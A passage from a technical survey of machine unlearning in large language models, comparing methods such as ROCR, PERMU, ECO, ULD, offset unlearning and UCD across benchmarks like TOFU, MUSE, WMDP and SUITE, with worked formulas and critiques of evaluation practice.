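|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 58 | 34 | 6 | 19 |
| DPO | 49 | 27 | 4 | 12 |
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 49 | 20 | 15 |
| NPO | 47 | 53 | 20 | 17 |
| ROCR | 71 | 60 | 25 | 29 |

Refusal training and DPO worked best on the question format closest to their training data. They also lowered the probability of correct answers to simple questions about people the model should remember, by 48% and 33% respectively. This fits the excessive ignorance that Yuan and colleagues describe. Gradient ascent and NPO affected simple questions and fill-in-the-blank questions about equally, but had much less effect when the answer required a letter or a spelling.

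The percentages make forgetting on multiple choice look somewhat weaker than it is. Guessing gives the right letter about a quarter of the time, so complete forgetting would lower the probability only from 71% to about 25%, a relative drop of about 65%. Even so, refusal training caused hardly any forgetting, leaving the probability at 67%.

Results on Mistral-7B were less regular. Gradient ascent lowered the multiple-choice probability by 3%, while refusal training lowered it by 11%. On Llama, gradient ascent had the larger effect. NPO lowered the spelling probability by 80% for people the model should forget, but also by 72% for people it should remember, so most of the drop was general damage.

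### Redirecting a name

All these questions require the model to recognise the person, so Ye and colleagues designed ROCR (rank-one concept redirection) to target that recognition. Earlier research suggests that language models gather information about a subject at the last token of its name, where the early layers add associated facts. ROCR changes one weight matrix in such a layer so that King's name produces the internal representation of someone else, such as Donald Trump.

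The method first runs five sentences containing King's name through the model and averages the input to that matrix at the end of the name. This average is $k_f$. It then computes $R$, the difference between the layer's typical representations of Trump and of King, which is the change that the matrix has to add to its output. The new weights follow from a formula, without any training:

$$\hat{W} = W + R\,k_f^{\top}P\,\big(k_f k_f^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}$$

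$W$ is the old matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix. $P$ removes the directions that other text uses. Ye and colleagues estimated these directions from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, King's name gives (3, 0), and other text uses only the second number. $P$ then keeps only the first number, so the formula adds 90% of $R$ to the output for King and nothing to the output for an ordinary input such as (0, 2). Once $P$ is available, redirecting one person takes 21 seconds, while DPO can take 40 minutes.

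ROCR had the largest effect on every form in the table, and on both models it lowered the probability of retained answers by at most 8%. But the probability of the correct answer letter for forgotten people was still 54%. The method also makes the model state falsehoods about a real person, such as that King's first novel was "The Art of the Deal". Redirecting the name to random noise worked almost as well, which suggests that most of the effect comes from disrupting recognition and that the false biography may be avoidable.

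A more basic limit is that ROCR needs a name to redirect. The question "Who wrote *Carrie*?" asks for a fact about King without naming him, and none of ORT's four forms targets such reversed questions.

### Reversed questions and questions with several steps

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) includes reversed questions in its benchmark, UGBench. Suppose a model has to forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles. UGBench would test this with a paraphrase, an alias ("Charles Philip Arthur George") and the reversed question of who William's father is. It would also include a question about the birthday of Prince Charles's son, which takes an extra step of reasoning. The model may retain William's birthday, but it should no longer be able to give it when the question identifies him only as Charles's son.

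On the small model Phi, none of the 13 existing methods came close to the retrained reference on reversed questions or questions with an extra step. Their ROUGE scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were between 82 and 97 on reversed questions, compared with 50 for the reference, and between 82 and 99 on questions with an extra step, compared with 49 for the reference.

An experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, separates wording from reasoning more clearly. After NPO with a retain loss, ROUGE was 57.5 on the forget questions, 58.9 on paraphrases and 74.2 on questions that need an extra reasoning step. Forgetting carried over to the paraphrases but apparently much less to the questions with the extra step. There are no scores from before unlearning, so part of the gap may come from the questions themselves.

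Wang and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because the correct answer often reappears in the model's middle layers and because paraphrases of the answer keep some of their probability. Their method, PERMU, is meant to address both problems by making the model behave as if it had not recognised the subject of the question.

PERMU first measures how sensitive the model is to each token of a forget question, using the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's embedding (its numerical representation at the model's input). When the loss is a single number, this eigenvalue is the squared length of the gradient. PERMU then adds random noise to the embeddings of the 40% most sensitive tokens, which tend to include the subject's name, and runs the model on both the clean and the noisy question. It subtracts a tenth of the next-token probabilities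 for the clean question from those for the noisy one. Finally, it fine-tunes the model to produce the result when given the clean question, with the usual retain loss.

When the question is which sport Lionel Messi plays, "soccer" might have a probability of 0.83 for the clean question and 0.001 for the noisy one. Its target is then 0.001 − 0.083 = −0.082. A negative target means that the loss keeps falling as the token becomes less likely, as in gradient ascent. A filler word such as "the", with a probability of 0.57 for the noisy question and almost zero for the clean one, keeps a target of about 0.57. The method resembles Eldan and Russinovich's use of generic names, but it uses noise instead of a dictionary. With sensitivity measurement, each training step takes 156 seconds. A variant that adds noise to the whole name takes 24 seconds, about the same as gradient ascent with a retain loss.

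The paper reports that PERMU improves on the best other method by up to 50.40% on the original questions and 40.73% on what it calls implicit knowledge. Both figures are for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% split. They measure the relative reduction in the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer, not the share of facts forgotten. The table gives these probabilities as percentages, with the paraphrase results for the other two splits.

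| Questions | Best other method | PERMU | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% split, original | 78.7 | 39.0 | 14.6 |
| 5% split, paraphrased | 53.4 | 31.6 | 12.3 |
| 1% split, paraphrased | 29.1 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| 10% split, paraphrased | 41.2 | 40.9 | 12.1 |

The first row gives the 50.40%, since (78.67 − 39.02) / 78.67 = 0.504, and the second gives the 40.73%. "Implicit knowledge" here therefore means paraphrased TOFU questions, not the harder reversed or multi-step ones. PERMU's advantage on paraphrases almost disappears on the 10% split. PERMU also lowered the probability of correct answers on the 5% split's retain set to 84.7%, while every other method kept it above 94%. This loss does not show in Model Utility, because that score also covers real authors and general facts, where PERMU did better than the other methods.

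### Why forgetting and retaining should generalise differently

Peleg and colleagues argue that unlearning requires two opposite kinds of generalisation. The facts to forget are few, but forgetting has to extend to every way of asking about them, including indirect ones. The model should retain everything else it knows, which nobody can list, so a small retain set has to protect a vast amount of knowledge outside it.

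Three of their questions show why this is hard. After unlearning, the model should fail to answer "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" It should also fail when asked how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, although that wording mentions neither Challenger nor liftoff. But it should still answer the question about Usain Bolt's 100-metre time, which looks more like the original than the rewording does. A method that spreads forgetting by surface similarity will therefore miss the reworded question and wrongly suppress the answer about Bolt.

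SUITE has direct, reversed and indirect questions for each of the 25 Challenger facts, with 15 variants of each question. A fact counts as forgotten only if no variant elicits it. The next table shows the percentage of facts that remained in Llama-3.2-3B after training on simple data, which has only direct forget questions, and after training on SUITE's data. The middle columns count facts elicited by a direct or an indirect question.

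| Method | Direct: simple / SUITE | Direct or indirect: simple / SUITE | Reversed: simple / SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0 / 4 | 12 / 4 | 8 / 0 |
| NPO | 16 / 8 | 28 / 12 | 92 / 0 |
| RMU | 4 / 8 | 80 / 68 | 100 / 96 |

NPO improved greatly on reversed questions, but SUITE's training data include such questions, so the result mostly shows that training on a form of question helps with that form. On indirect questions, which appear only in the test, better data also helped NPO and GradDiff, but by less, and models unlearned with RMU still revealed most of the facts. Wider coverage therefore seems to produce some generalisation to unseen forms, though an operator cannot cover every form in advance.

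Testing many variants also changes the measured amount of forgetting. *Unlearning That Lasts* introduced a similar strict rule for LPF, a set of 100 questions about lesser-known historical events, with 15 paraphrases of each. It found that, compared with asking each question once, the rule raised accuracy by up to 43% after unlearning, but also by 31% for the original model. Part of the increase therefore comes from giving a model more attempts, so a strict score is hard to interpret without the original model's score.

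### A common test for methods and metrics

Comparisons between benchmarks used to be difficult partly because the software differed. The TOFU and MUSE versions of NPO used different formulations, and RMU came only with WMDP. *OpenUnlearning* brought nine methods and the three benchmarks into one framework, so a researcher can write a method once and run it on all three.

It also tests the metrics. Its creators trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Half learned the facts about the authors in TOFU's 10% forget set, from questions and answers, paraphrases or biographies, and the other half trained on similar material without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen model that knows the facts above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. ROUGE reached only 0.79, while the Truth Ratio reached 0.95.

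A second test checks whether a metric's results are stable. The researchers stored unlearned models at lower numerical precision, which adds no knowledge, so a rise in the score suggests that the metric had missed knowledge the model still held. They also trained the models briefly on the forget set and compared how fast the scores recovered with how fast a retrained reference model learned the same facts. Unusually fast recovery suggests that the knowledge had never been removed.

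Extraction Strength did best overall. It measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest. If the model can correctly finish a 20-token answer after seeing the first five tokens, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The Truth Ratio was less stable, and most membership inference tests had high faithfulness but poor stability. This is a problem for MUSE, whose privacy score depends on such a test. But the evidence comes from one small model and one TOFU split, so the ranking of metrics may not carry over to news articles or virology.

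### How rankings change

The same project ranked eight methods on TOFU's 10% split. The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. Privacy here means similarity to the retrained reference on four membership inference tests. The table shows five of the methods, and its last column gives the harmonic mean without privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
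|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Leaving privacy out of the score moves GradDiff from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth, although the models and their answers are the same in both rankings. The retrained reference scores only 0.31 on forgetting and would get about 0.47 under the formula without privacy, far below GradDiff. Under that formula, a method can score higher by forgetting more than the reference does, which makes sense only if the target has to become unavailable.

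Rankings also change between datasets. On LPF, *Unlearning That Lasts* could still elicit 6% of the facts after NPO and 32% after SimNPO. On questions from RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, the order was reversed, with 50.4% for NPO and 42.7% for SimNPO. But the experiments also differed in the model and the format of the forget data. The LPF experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and forget questions with paraphrases, while the RWKU experiment used Phi-3 Mini and paragraphs of text.

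Changing only the model can change how unlearning methods rank. Peleg and colleagues had models forget four topics one after another and measured the average share of facts that remained under the strict rule. Among five methods on Llama-3.2-3B, NPO came third with 29% and GradDiff last with 38%. On Ministral-3-3B they swapped places, with 36% for NPO and 6% for GradDiff. However, GradDiff also lowered that model's accuracy on retained questions from 53.1% to 39.9%.

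Wang and colleagues compared eight methods on MUSE and WMDP in a small experiment. They divided each model's general performance by its average score on the forget data, so higher is better. RMU came second on WMDP with 0.90 and last on MUSE with 0.50. On TOFU, *OpenUnlearning* placed it second. All eight methods scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on WMDP, so RMU's second place there is weak evidence that it suits science but not novels. The experiment also used different models for the two benchmarks, only 50 forget examples from WMDP and 40 from MUSE, and text overlap instead of WMDP's usual multiple-choice accuracy. It supports only the conclusion that a good rank on one benchmark does not guarantee a good rank on another.

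### Settings tuned for each dataset

Tuning separately for each dataset can make a less general method look better in published results. Suppose method A scores 0.8 on a biography and 0.3 on a news archive with a low learning rate, and the reverse with a high one. Method B scores 0.7 on both with either rate. If researchers choose the best rate for each dataset, A appears better, with 0.8 on both. An operator who has to choose one rate in advance would average 0.55 with A and 0.7 with B.

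This matters in practice because settings that work well for one forget set often work less well for another. Ren and colleagues describe gradient ascent as highly sensitive to its settings, and NPO needed much larger retain weights for larger TOFU forget sets. *Unlearning That Lasts* doubled the number of people to forget from 10 to 20 without changing the settings of its method, JensUn, which trains the model towards a fixed refusal. The share of RWKU questions that still elicited the facts rose from 6.1% to 16.9%.

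A method's ranking also depends on what it is tuned for. *OpenUnlearning* allowed each method 27 tuning trials but selected the settings by forgetting and utility only. This was realistic, because selecting by privacy would have required a retrained reference, which an operator normally does not have. But it favoured settings that forget as much as possible, while the final ranking penalised methods for forgetting too much. GradDiff's last place therefore partly reflects the selection rule.

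Peleg and colleagues offer a better way to test generality. They tuned the methods on the Challenger disaster with Llama-3.2-3B, then had models forget that topic along with the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Their own method, JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse even after the beginning of a correct answer, left 3% of the facts on both Llama and Ministral. This is good evidence that the method works beyond the topic used for tuning, but not that it works on novels or virology papers, since all four topics consist of short facts about public events and people.

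### The 2024 criticism and what later benchmarks repaired

Many of these concerns go back to October 2024, when Thaker, Hu and colleagues argued in *Position* that unlearning benchmarks were weak measures of progress. They looked at 72 papers from that year and found that 82% relied on separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. They deliberately avoided clever attacks and changed the tests only in ways an ordinary user might.

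One experiment replaced a wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget data, and left the correct option in place. The original model's accuracy rose slightly, while the RMU model's fell by about 28 points, almost to chance. The same paper also tested TOFU prompts that combine a forget question with a retain question, as BLUR later did. A model trained on refusals declined to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forget questions, let the model answer both.

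Thaker and colleagues also showed how easily a method can exploit a benchmark. In TOFU, the question or its answer always contains the author's full name, with one exception in the 10% split. A filter that refuses whenever a forgotten author's name appears was right on at least 99.7% of the forget questions and all of the retain questions. On WMDP, ECO's classifier relied on the word "college", which the testing software added to many of the retain questions but not to the forget questions. Without this addition, the classifier did worse than chance.

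Later benchmarks fixed several of these problems. BLUR added mixed prompts to the test, and *OpenUnlearning* evaluates TOFU models on paraphrases instead of the original training questions. SUITE uses separate questions for training and testing, uses different language models to paraphrase each set, and reserves some retain topics for the test. A filter for the word "Challenger" would do badly on SUITE because it would block harmless questions about the Challenger Deep and miss indirect questions about the shuttle disaster.

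How researchers select settings remains a weak point. *OpenUnlearning* notes that the field has no agreed rule for which metrics researchers may use to choose a model and which they should save for the final evaluation. Even Peleg and colleagues include the topic they tuned on in their final averages.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of a method's generality would fix the procedure, the software, the definition of success for each kind of target, and the rule and budget for choosing settings. Researchers would choose settings on a few development targets and use the same settings on new ones. They could also retune for each target, with the same budget for every method, and report that result separately. The difference between the two results would show how much of a method's apparent generality comes from tuning.

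The test would vary the kind of target, the source and size of the forget set, the model, and the form of the questions, including some forms absent from training. It would need to run every method on every combination of model and target, because otherwise a change in ranking could come from either the model or the target, as in the comparison of LPF and RWKU. Each table would include the original model and, where one exists, a retrained reference. Scores from different benchmarks should stay separate, because the average of a p-value from TOFU and an accuracy from WMDP has no clear meaning.

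Such a test would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Five methods, three models and four targets make 60 combinations, and 27 tuning trials for each would require 1,620 runs. *OpenUnlearning* reports a turnaround of about 15 minutes for experiments with its smallest TOFU model. At that speed, the runs would take about 17 days on a single GPU, though larger models and longer texts would take considerably longer.

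## Levels of access, and unlearning by correcting next-token scores

Most of the methods discussed so far change the model's weights, so using them requires access to the weights. The 2024 demand for generality also extends to methods that work in "black-box scenarios". Researchers use that phrase in at least three ways, so a method can be black-box in one sense and white-box in another.

### Three meanings of "black-box"

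In the demand for generality, the term describes what the party doing the unlearning can touch, so gradient ascent is a white-box method.

Work on evaluation and security often uses "gray box" to describe what a tester or attacker can see. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a gray box setting in which users send prompts and receive replies or the scores of the output tokens. The operator still has the whole model, so the label does not restrict what the unlearning method may use.

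Krishnan and colleagues use a third meaning, based on whether a method locates the parts of the model that hold the target. They call ordinary gradient methods black-box because these update the model without looking for such parts. White-box methods find and neutralise particular components, and grey-box methods restrict gradient descent to weights that an earlier analysis picked out. Gradient ascent is therefore white-box by the first meaning and black-box by this one.

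Even researchers who mean the same thing by "black-box" can disagree about when the term applies. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents its method as suitable for black-box models because it needs no access to the large model's weights. Ren and colleagues call the same large model "graybox" because the method needs its scores for all possible next tokens. Listing what a party can do with a model is clearer than using these labels.

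| Access | What the party can do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Train the model or alter its components | The developer, or the host of an open-weight model |
| Input embeddings | Change the vectors that represent the prompt | Whoever runs the model |
| All next-token scores | Raise or lower any token's score before a program picks one | Whoever runs the model, but rarely an API customer |
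| Text only | Send prompts and read replies | An API customer |

An API customer's software calls a model that runs on another company's computers. The host of an open-weight model has downloaded the weights and in principle has every kind of access in the table, but may lack the hardware to train. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (*UCD*, 2025) could not run the existing weight-changing methods on Llama2-70B even with eight H200 GPUs, but four were enough for their own method, which only corrects scores.

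Developers may also prefer not to change a deployed model. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CBD*, point out that changing one can involve validation, approval and redeployment, which may take too long when a deletion request is urgent. The access a method needs is therefore a minimum, and parties with more access may also have good reasons to use the method.

### Changing the prompt's embeddings

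A method can leave a model's weights unchanged and still not be black-box in the sense that matters for generality. *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Bhaila, Van and Wu, 2024) describes one such method, SPUL, which places extra vectors, typically 30, in front of the embeddings of a prompt's tokens. These vectors need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts only these vectors, and the operator then adds the same ones to every query.

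The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_f$ rewards a generic answer such as "unknown" for each item in the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ rewards the correct answer for each item in the retain set. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ penalises differences between the model's predictions on retain items with and without the extra vectors. Training the vectors on these losses requires passing gradients back through the entire frozen model, so SPUL needs access to the weights, as Bhaila and colleagues acknowledge. SPUL also does not save much time, since one pass over the training data took about as long as with gradient ascent plus a retain loss.

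In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B had learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the forget set consisted of reviews that mention certain people. SPUL lowered accuracy on these reviews from 99.7% to 13.0%, while accuracy on the retain set fell only from 99.9% to 99.2%. Accuracy also fell on new reviews mentioning the same people, from 96.1% to 16.1%. Gradient ascent with a retain loss did almost as well, with 13.8% on the forget set and 97.2% on the retain set. SPUL was less successful on longer Yelp reviews, where forget accuracy remained at 55.0% and retain accuracy fell from 99.3% to 89.7%.

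These numbers look impressive only if the aim is to make answers unavailable. Before unlearning, the model correctly classified 96% of the new reviews, which it had never seen, so a model retrained without the forget set would probably still classify most such reviews correctly. SPUL instead stops the model from giving answers that it could work out from the input text. The experiments also cover only classification and multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about unlearning a novel or a biography.

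Embedding-COrrupted prompts (ECO), the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues, needs somewhat less access. A separate, smaller model first classifies each prompt as inside or outside the unlearning scope. Prompts outside the scope go to the language model unchanged. For prompts inside it, ECO adds noise to the embeddings, by default to only the first number in each token's vector, and the language model answers the corrupted prompt.

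The operator has to choose the strength of the noise, $\sigma$. ECO looks for a strength at which the model's scores on chosen measures match those expected of a retrained model. For multiple-choice questions, the expected accuracy can be set to chance. If $d(\sigma)$ is the average gap between actual and expected scores, each step of the search is

$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = \sigma - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma+\mu)-d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

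where $\mu$ is a small change in strength and $\eta$ sets the step size. Suppose the current strength is 5 and $\mu$ is 0.1. If the gap is 0.30 at a strength of 4.9 and 0.26 at 5.1, the slope is −0.04/0.2 = −0.2, so with $\eta = 5$ the new strength is 6. The search only runs the model forwards and compares results, so it does not need gradients. But someone still has to feed altered embeddings into the model, which a service that accepts only text does not allow.

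ECO's results are unusually consistent across models. Liu, Wang and colleagues tuned the strength of the noise on Zephyr-7B with 100 synthetic questions, then used the same strength for other models. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 64.2% to 24.7% for Zephyr-7B and from 76.5% to 23.2% for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which has 236 billion weights. MMLU accuracy did not change for either model. ECO also reduced Zephyr's accuracy on economics questions from 58.1% to 20.6%, while its accuracy on the related subject of econometrics stayed at 47.4%.

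Perfect retention is not very surprising, because any prompt the classifier lets through reaches the original model. Retained performance can fall only when the classifier wrongly flags a prompt, so the scores mostly measure the classifier. On WMDP, the classifier relied on the stray word "college", and for TOFU it had trained on the entire forget set used in the test. Using one strength for many models is evidence of method generality, but a new target still needs a new classifier and examples to train it.

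### How a score correction works

Other methods intervene at the end of the computation instead of changing the prompt. At each step of a reply, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. A program turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the text so far is "Isaac Newton was a famous" and only three tokens can follow: "physicist" with a score of 4, "writer" with 2 and "sailor" with 1. Their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. An offset of −3 on "physicist" changes the scores to 1, 2 and 1, and the probabilities to about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. A program that always picks the most likely token now writes "writer". A program that samples from these probabilities still writes "physicist" about once in five attempts, so how well a correction hides an answer depends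 partly on how the program chooses tokens.

Adding the same number to all three scores would not change the tokens' probabilities. A useful correction therefore has to vary between tokens when the prompt concerns the target and be nearly the same for every token otherwise. Unlearning from logit difference (ULD) and offset unlearning both use small models to produce such a correction, but train them for nearly opposite purposes.

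### An assistant with reversed goals

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, train an assistant model to remember what the large model should forget. At each step, ULD subtracts the assistant's scores from those of the large model:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{large}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{assistant}}$$

If the assistant gives "physicist" a score of 4 and the other two tokens 0, then with $\alpha = 0.75$, the value used for TOFU, the correction is −3, as in the example. For "Aristotle was a famous", an ideal assistant scores all tokens equally, so the large model's probabilities don't change.

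The assistant's training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[-\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[H(U,\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the assistant's trainable weights and $\beta$ sets the weight of the retain set. The first term is ordinary training on the forget set. In the second, $H$ is the cross-entropy between the assistant's predictions and $U$, the distribution that gives every token the same probability, so it is smallest when the assistant has no preference between tokens.

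Reversing the goals avoids two weaknesses of gradient ascent. Both loss terms have a minimum, and the method depends less on the retain set to protect the large model's other knowledge. If the small assistant never learned that knowledge, subtracting its scores should have little effect there, although nothing guarantees that the scores will be flat on every unfamiliar subject.

Ji and colleagues build the assistant from the large model's first layers (8 of 32 for Llama-2) and train fewer than 20 million added weights. This makes training more than three times as fast as NPO, but copying the layers requires access to the weights. Someone with access only to scores would need a separate small model with the same vocabulary.

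The assistant's training data matter as much as its loss. For TOFU, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the forget questions and answers for the assistant's forget set, and wrote false answers to the same questions for its retain set. The false answers keep the assistant from favouring any reply that has the right form. On the 10% split, Forget Quality was 10⁻⁷ without either addition and 0.52 with both. With paraphrases alone it was 0.51, but Model Utility was 0.55, compared with 0.62 with both. Ji and colleagues note that suitable additions may be hard to create for other datasets. For example, it is easy to write false answers to a question about someone's birthplace, but there is no obvious equivalent for a page of a novel. They used only paraphrases in their Harry Potter experiment.

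### A pair of small models

Offset unlearning starts with two identical copies of a small model. One copy stays frozen, and training changes the other. The method adds the difference between them to the large model's scores:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{frozen}})$$

Before training, the two copies agree and the correction is zero. The operator then applies an unlearning loss, such as gradient ascent, to the combined prediction of all three models, but updates only the tuned copy. If the frozen copy gives "physicist" a score of 5 and the tuned copy gives it 2 after training, the correction with $\alpha = 1$ is again −3. Because the operator can substitute other losses, offset unlearning is a general way to adapt existing methods to a model whose weights are inaccessible.

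Xie and colleagues print this formula with the difference reversed, as frozen minus tuned. In the example, that would add 3 to the score of "physicist" and raise its probability from 0.84 to 0.99. They explain that the correction moves the large model away from what the tuned copy has learned. This would make sense if the copy had memorised the forget set, as ULD's assistant does, but they describe it as updated by unlearning. Training with the reversed formula could still work, because the tuned copy could learn to raise the scores of forbidden tokens. But using the reversed formula with a pair trained in the original way will strengthen the answers it is meant to suppress.

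The strength $\alpha$ also has to suit the trained pair. Huang and colleagues trained with $\alpha = 1$ and then varied it when asking about Hina Ameen, an invented author who writes about geology. At 0.5 the answer was still geology, at 1 it was fluent but gave mythology instead, and at 5 it was gibberish.

### Results and later comparisons

Huang and colleagues tested offset unlearning on TOFU's 5% split, with Llama2-13B as the large model and two copies of Llama2-7B as the small ones. To compare methods fairly, they adjusted each one until the unlearned model's answers to the forget questions overlapped with the correct answers about as much as a retrained model's did. The table shows ROUGE scores, from 0 to 100, on questions the model should still answer.

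| Method | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Gradient ascent on the large model | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Gradient ascent through offsets | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Refusal training on the large model | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| Refusal training through offsets | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 |

With gradient ascent, the offsets preserved distant knowledge much better than direct training did, but did more damage to knowledge about the most similar authors. Refusal training preserved more in every column when applied directly than through offsets. The results support the claim that offsets can replace access to the weights, though how well they preserve other knowledge compared with direct training depends on the loss function and on how close that knowledge is to the target.

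Ji and colleagues compared ULD with NPO and with their own implementation of offset unlearning, this time with Llama-2-7B as the large model. NPO and offset unlearning also had a retain loss. The last column again gives the ROUGE score on retained authors. Before unlearning, this score was 98.2 and Model Utility was 0.62.

| Split and method | Forget Quality | Model Utility | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
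| 1%: ULD | 0.99 | 0.62 | 98.3 |
| 1%: NPO | 0.58 | 0.57 | 63.1 |
| 1%: Offset with NPO | 0.41 | 0.43 | 34.5 |
| 10%: ULD | 0.48 | 0.62 | 85.9 |
| 10%: NPO | 0.29 | 0.53 | 41.1 |
| 10%: Offset with NPO | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 34.8 |

ULD was clearly ahead in these 2024 results. The paper's claim that it loses 0% of Model Utility is correct to two decimals, but that figure doesn't show a 12-point drop on the authors most like the forgotten ones. ULD also worked on running text. After Mistral-7B had trained on passages from Harry Potter, ULD lowered the BLEU overlap between the model's continuations and the books from 8.02 to 0.67, compared with 0.74 before that training. Average accuracy on six general tests was 66.9% both before and after ULD.

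Offset unlearning looks worse here than in the original experiments partly because the test of forgetting is stricter. On the 5% split, its answers overlapped with the correct ones about as much as a retrained model's did (37.3 against 39.3), which would have satisfied the rule Huang and colleagues used. But Forget Quality was only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the probabilities of true and false answers still differed from the retrained model's.

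The 2026 comparison by Xie and colleagues, who propose a rival method that needs only text, is much less favourable to ULD. On the 1% split, ULD lowered the length-adjusted probability of the forgotten answers from 76% to 22%. On the 10% split, the probability fell only from 78% to 76%, although ROUGE fell from 92 to 19, so the model had mostly stopped giving the answers but still assigned them a high probability. Model Utility on that split fell from 75 to 62 on their 100-point scale. On WMDP, neither score-correcting method had much effect. Average accuracy was 51.0% for the original Zephyr-7B, 49.4% with ULD and 50.6% with offsets.

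These results do not prove that ULD fails on larger forget sets. Xie and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00015 for such methods on TOFU, whereas Ji and colleagues trained their assistant with 0.001. At the lower rate, the assistant may memorise less, which leaves less to subtract. If the offset experiments used the reversed formula with a pair trained in the original way, their scores don't measure offset unlearning as originally designed. But a method that needs the right learning rate, paraphrases and false answers to work is general only in the weaker sense.

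### When the correction matches retraining

Neither ULD nor offset unlearning directly estimates what a retrained model would predict. UCD, the method of Suriyakumar and colleagues, comes closer by training one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set. It subtracts their difference from the large model's log-probabilities:

$$\log P_{\text{new}} = \log P_{\text{large}} - \alpha\,(\log A_{\text{forget}} - \log A_{\text{retain}})$$

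The paper proves that this can exactly reproduce the retrained model, provided that the difference between the small models is proportional to the difference between the original large model and its retrained version, with the same factor $m$ for every token. Setting $\alpha = 1/m$ then cancels the effect of the forget set.

Suppose the forget set raised the log-probability of "physicist" by 3 in the large model, and the small models differ by 1.5. The factor $m$ is 0.5, so $\alpha = 2$ removes the whole increase. But if another token's log-probability rose by 2.4 in the large model and the small models differ by only 0.6, the same $\alpha$ removes 1.2, half of the increase. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that strict proportionality is unlikely in practice, because a small model may not learn everything that a large one learns from the same text.

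The approximation nevertheless worked well on MUSE's news articles, with Llama2-13B as the large model and Llama2-7B as the small one. In the table, scores closer to the retrained model's are better.

| Method | Verbatim continuation | Forgotten articles | Retained articles | Traces of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 0 |
| UCD | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 9.6 |
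| NPO with retain loss | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 64.6 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues left out MUSE's Harry Potter task because they could not obtain a small model that had never seen the books. News articles published after a model's training ended do not pose this problem. The method therefore suits recent or private text better than the famous works that publishers are most likely to complain about.

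Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, develop the same idea with small models of 1 to 1.3 billion weights. In their tests, $\alpha$ worked best at about 1.5, as expected if the small models show roughly two thirds of the large model's change. They also tried blocking the tokens on which the models diverge most. Their method clearly outperformed earlier ones on TOFU, but on MUSE it was only slightly better at removing knowledge and was less effective against verbatim continuation.

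The simplest small models tested were trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. They did surprisingly well on some MUSE tests, mostly on questions worded like the articles, but failed almost completely on TOFU. A trigram model may therefore be enough to block recitation, but suppressing a fact when it is worded differently takes a model that can interpret a question.

### What these methods need

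The access needed to prepare a method can differ from the access needed to run it.

| Method | To prepare it | To run it |
|---|---|---|
| SPUL | Gradients through the model | Input embeddings |
| ECO | The model's outputs for altered embeddings | Input embeddings |
| ULD | The model's first layers, or a small model with the same vocabulary | All next-token scores |
| Offset unlearning | All next-token scores for the training examples | All next-token scores |
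| UCD and Divergence Decoding | Trial runs to choose the strength | All next-token scores |

None of the methods in the table work with a service that returns only text. Huang and colleagues noted in 2024 that providers of proprietary models had begun to restrict access to full scores. A list of the few most likely tokens is a poor substitute because it omits the scores of tokens that might replace them. Even with full scores, a customer would have to choose each token and send the extended text back to get the next set of scores, which would make long replies slow. Score correction is therefore mainly useful to the company that runs the model.

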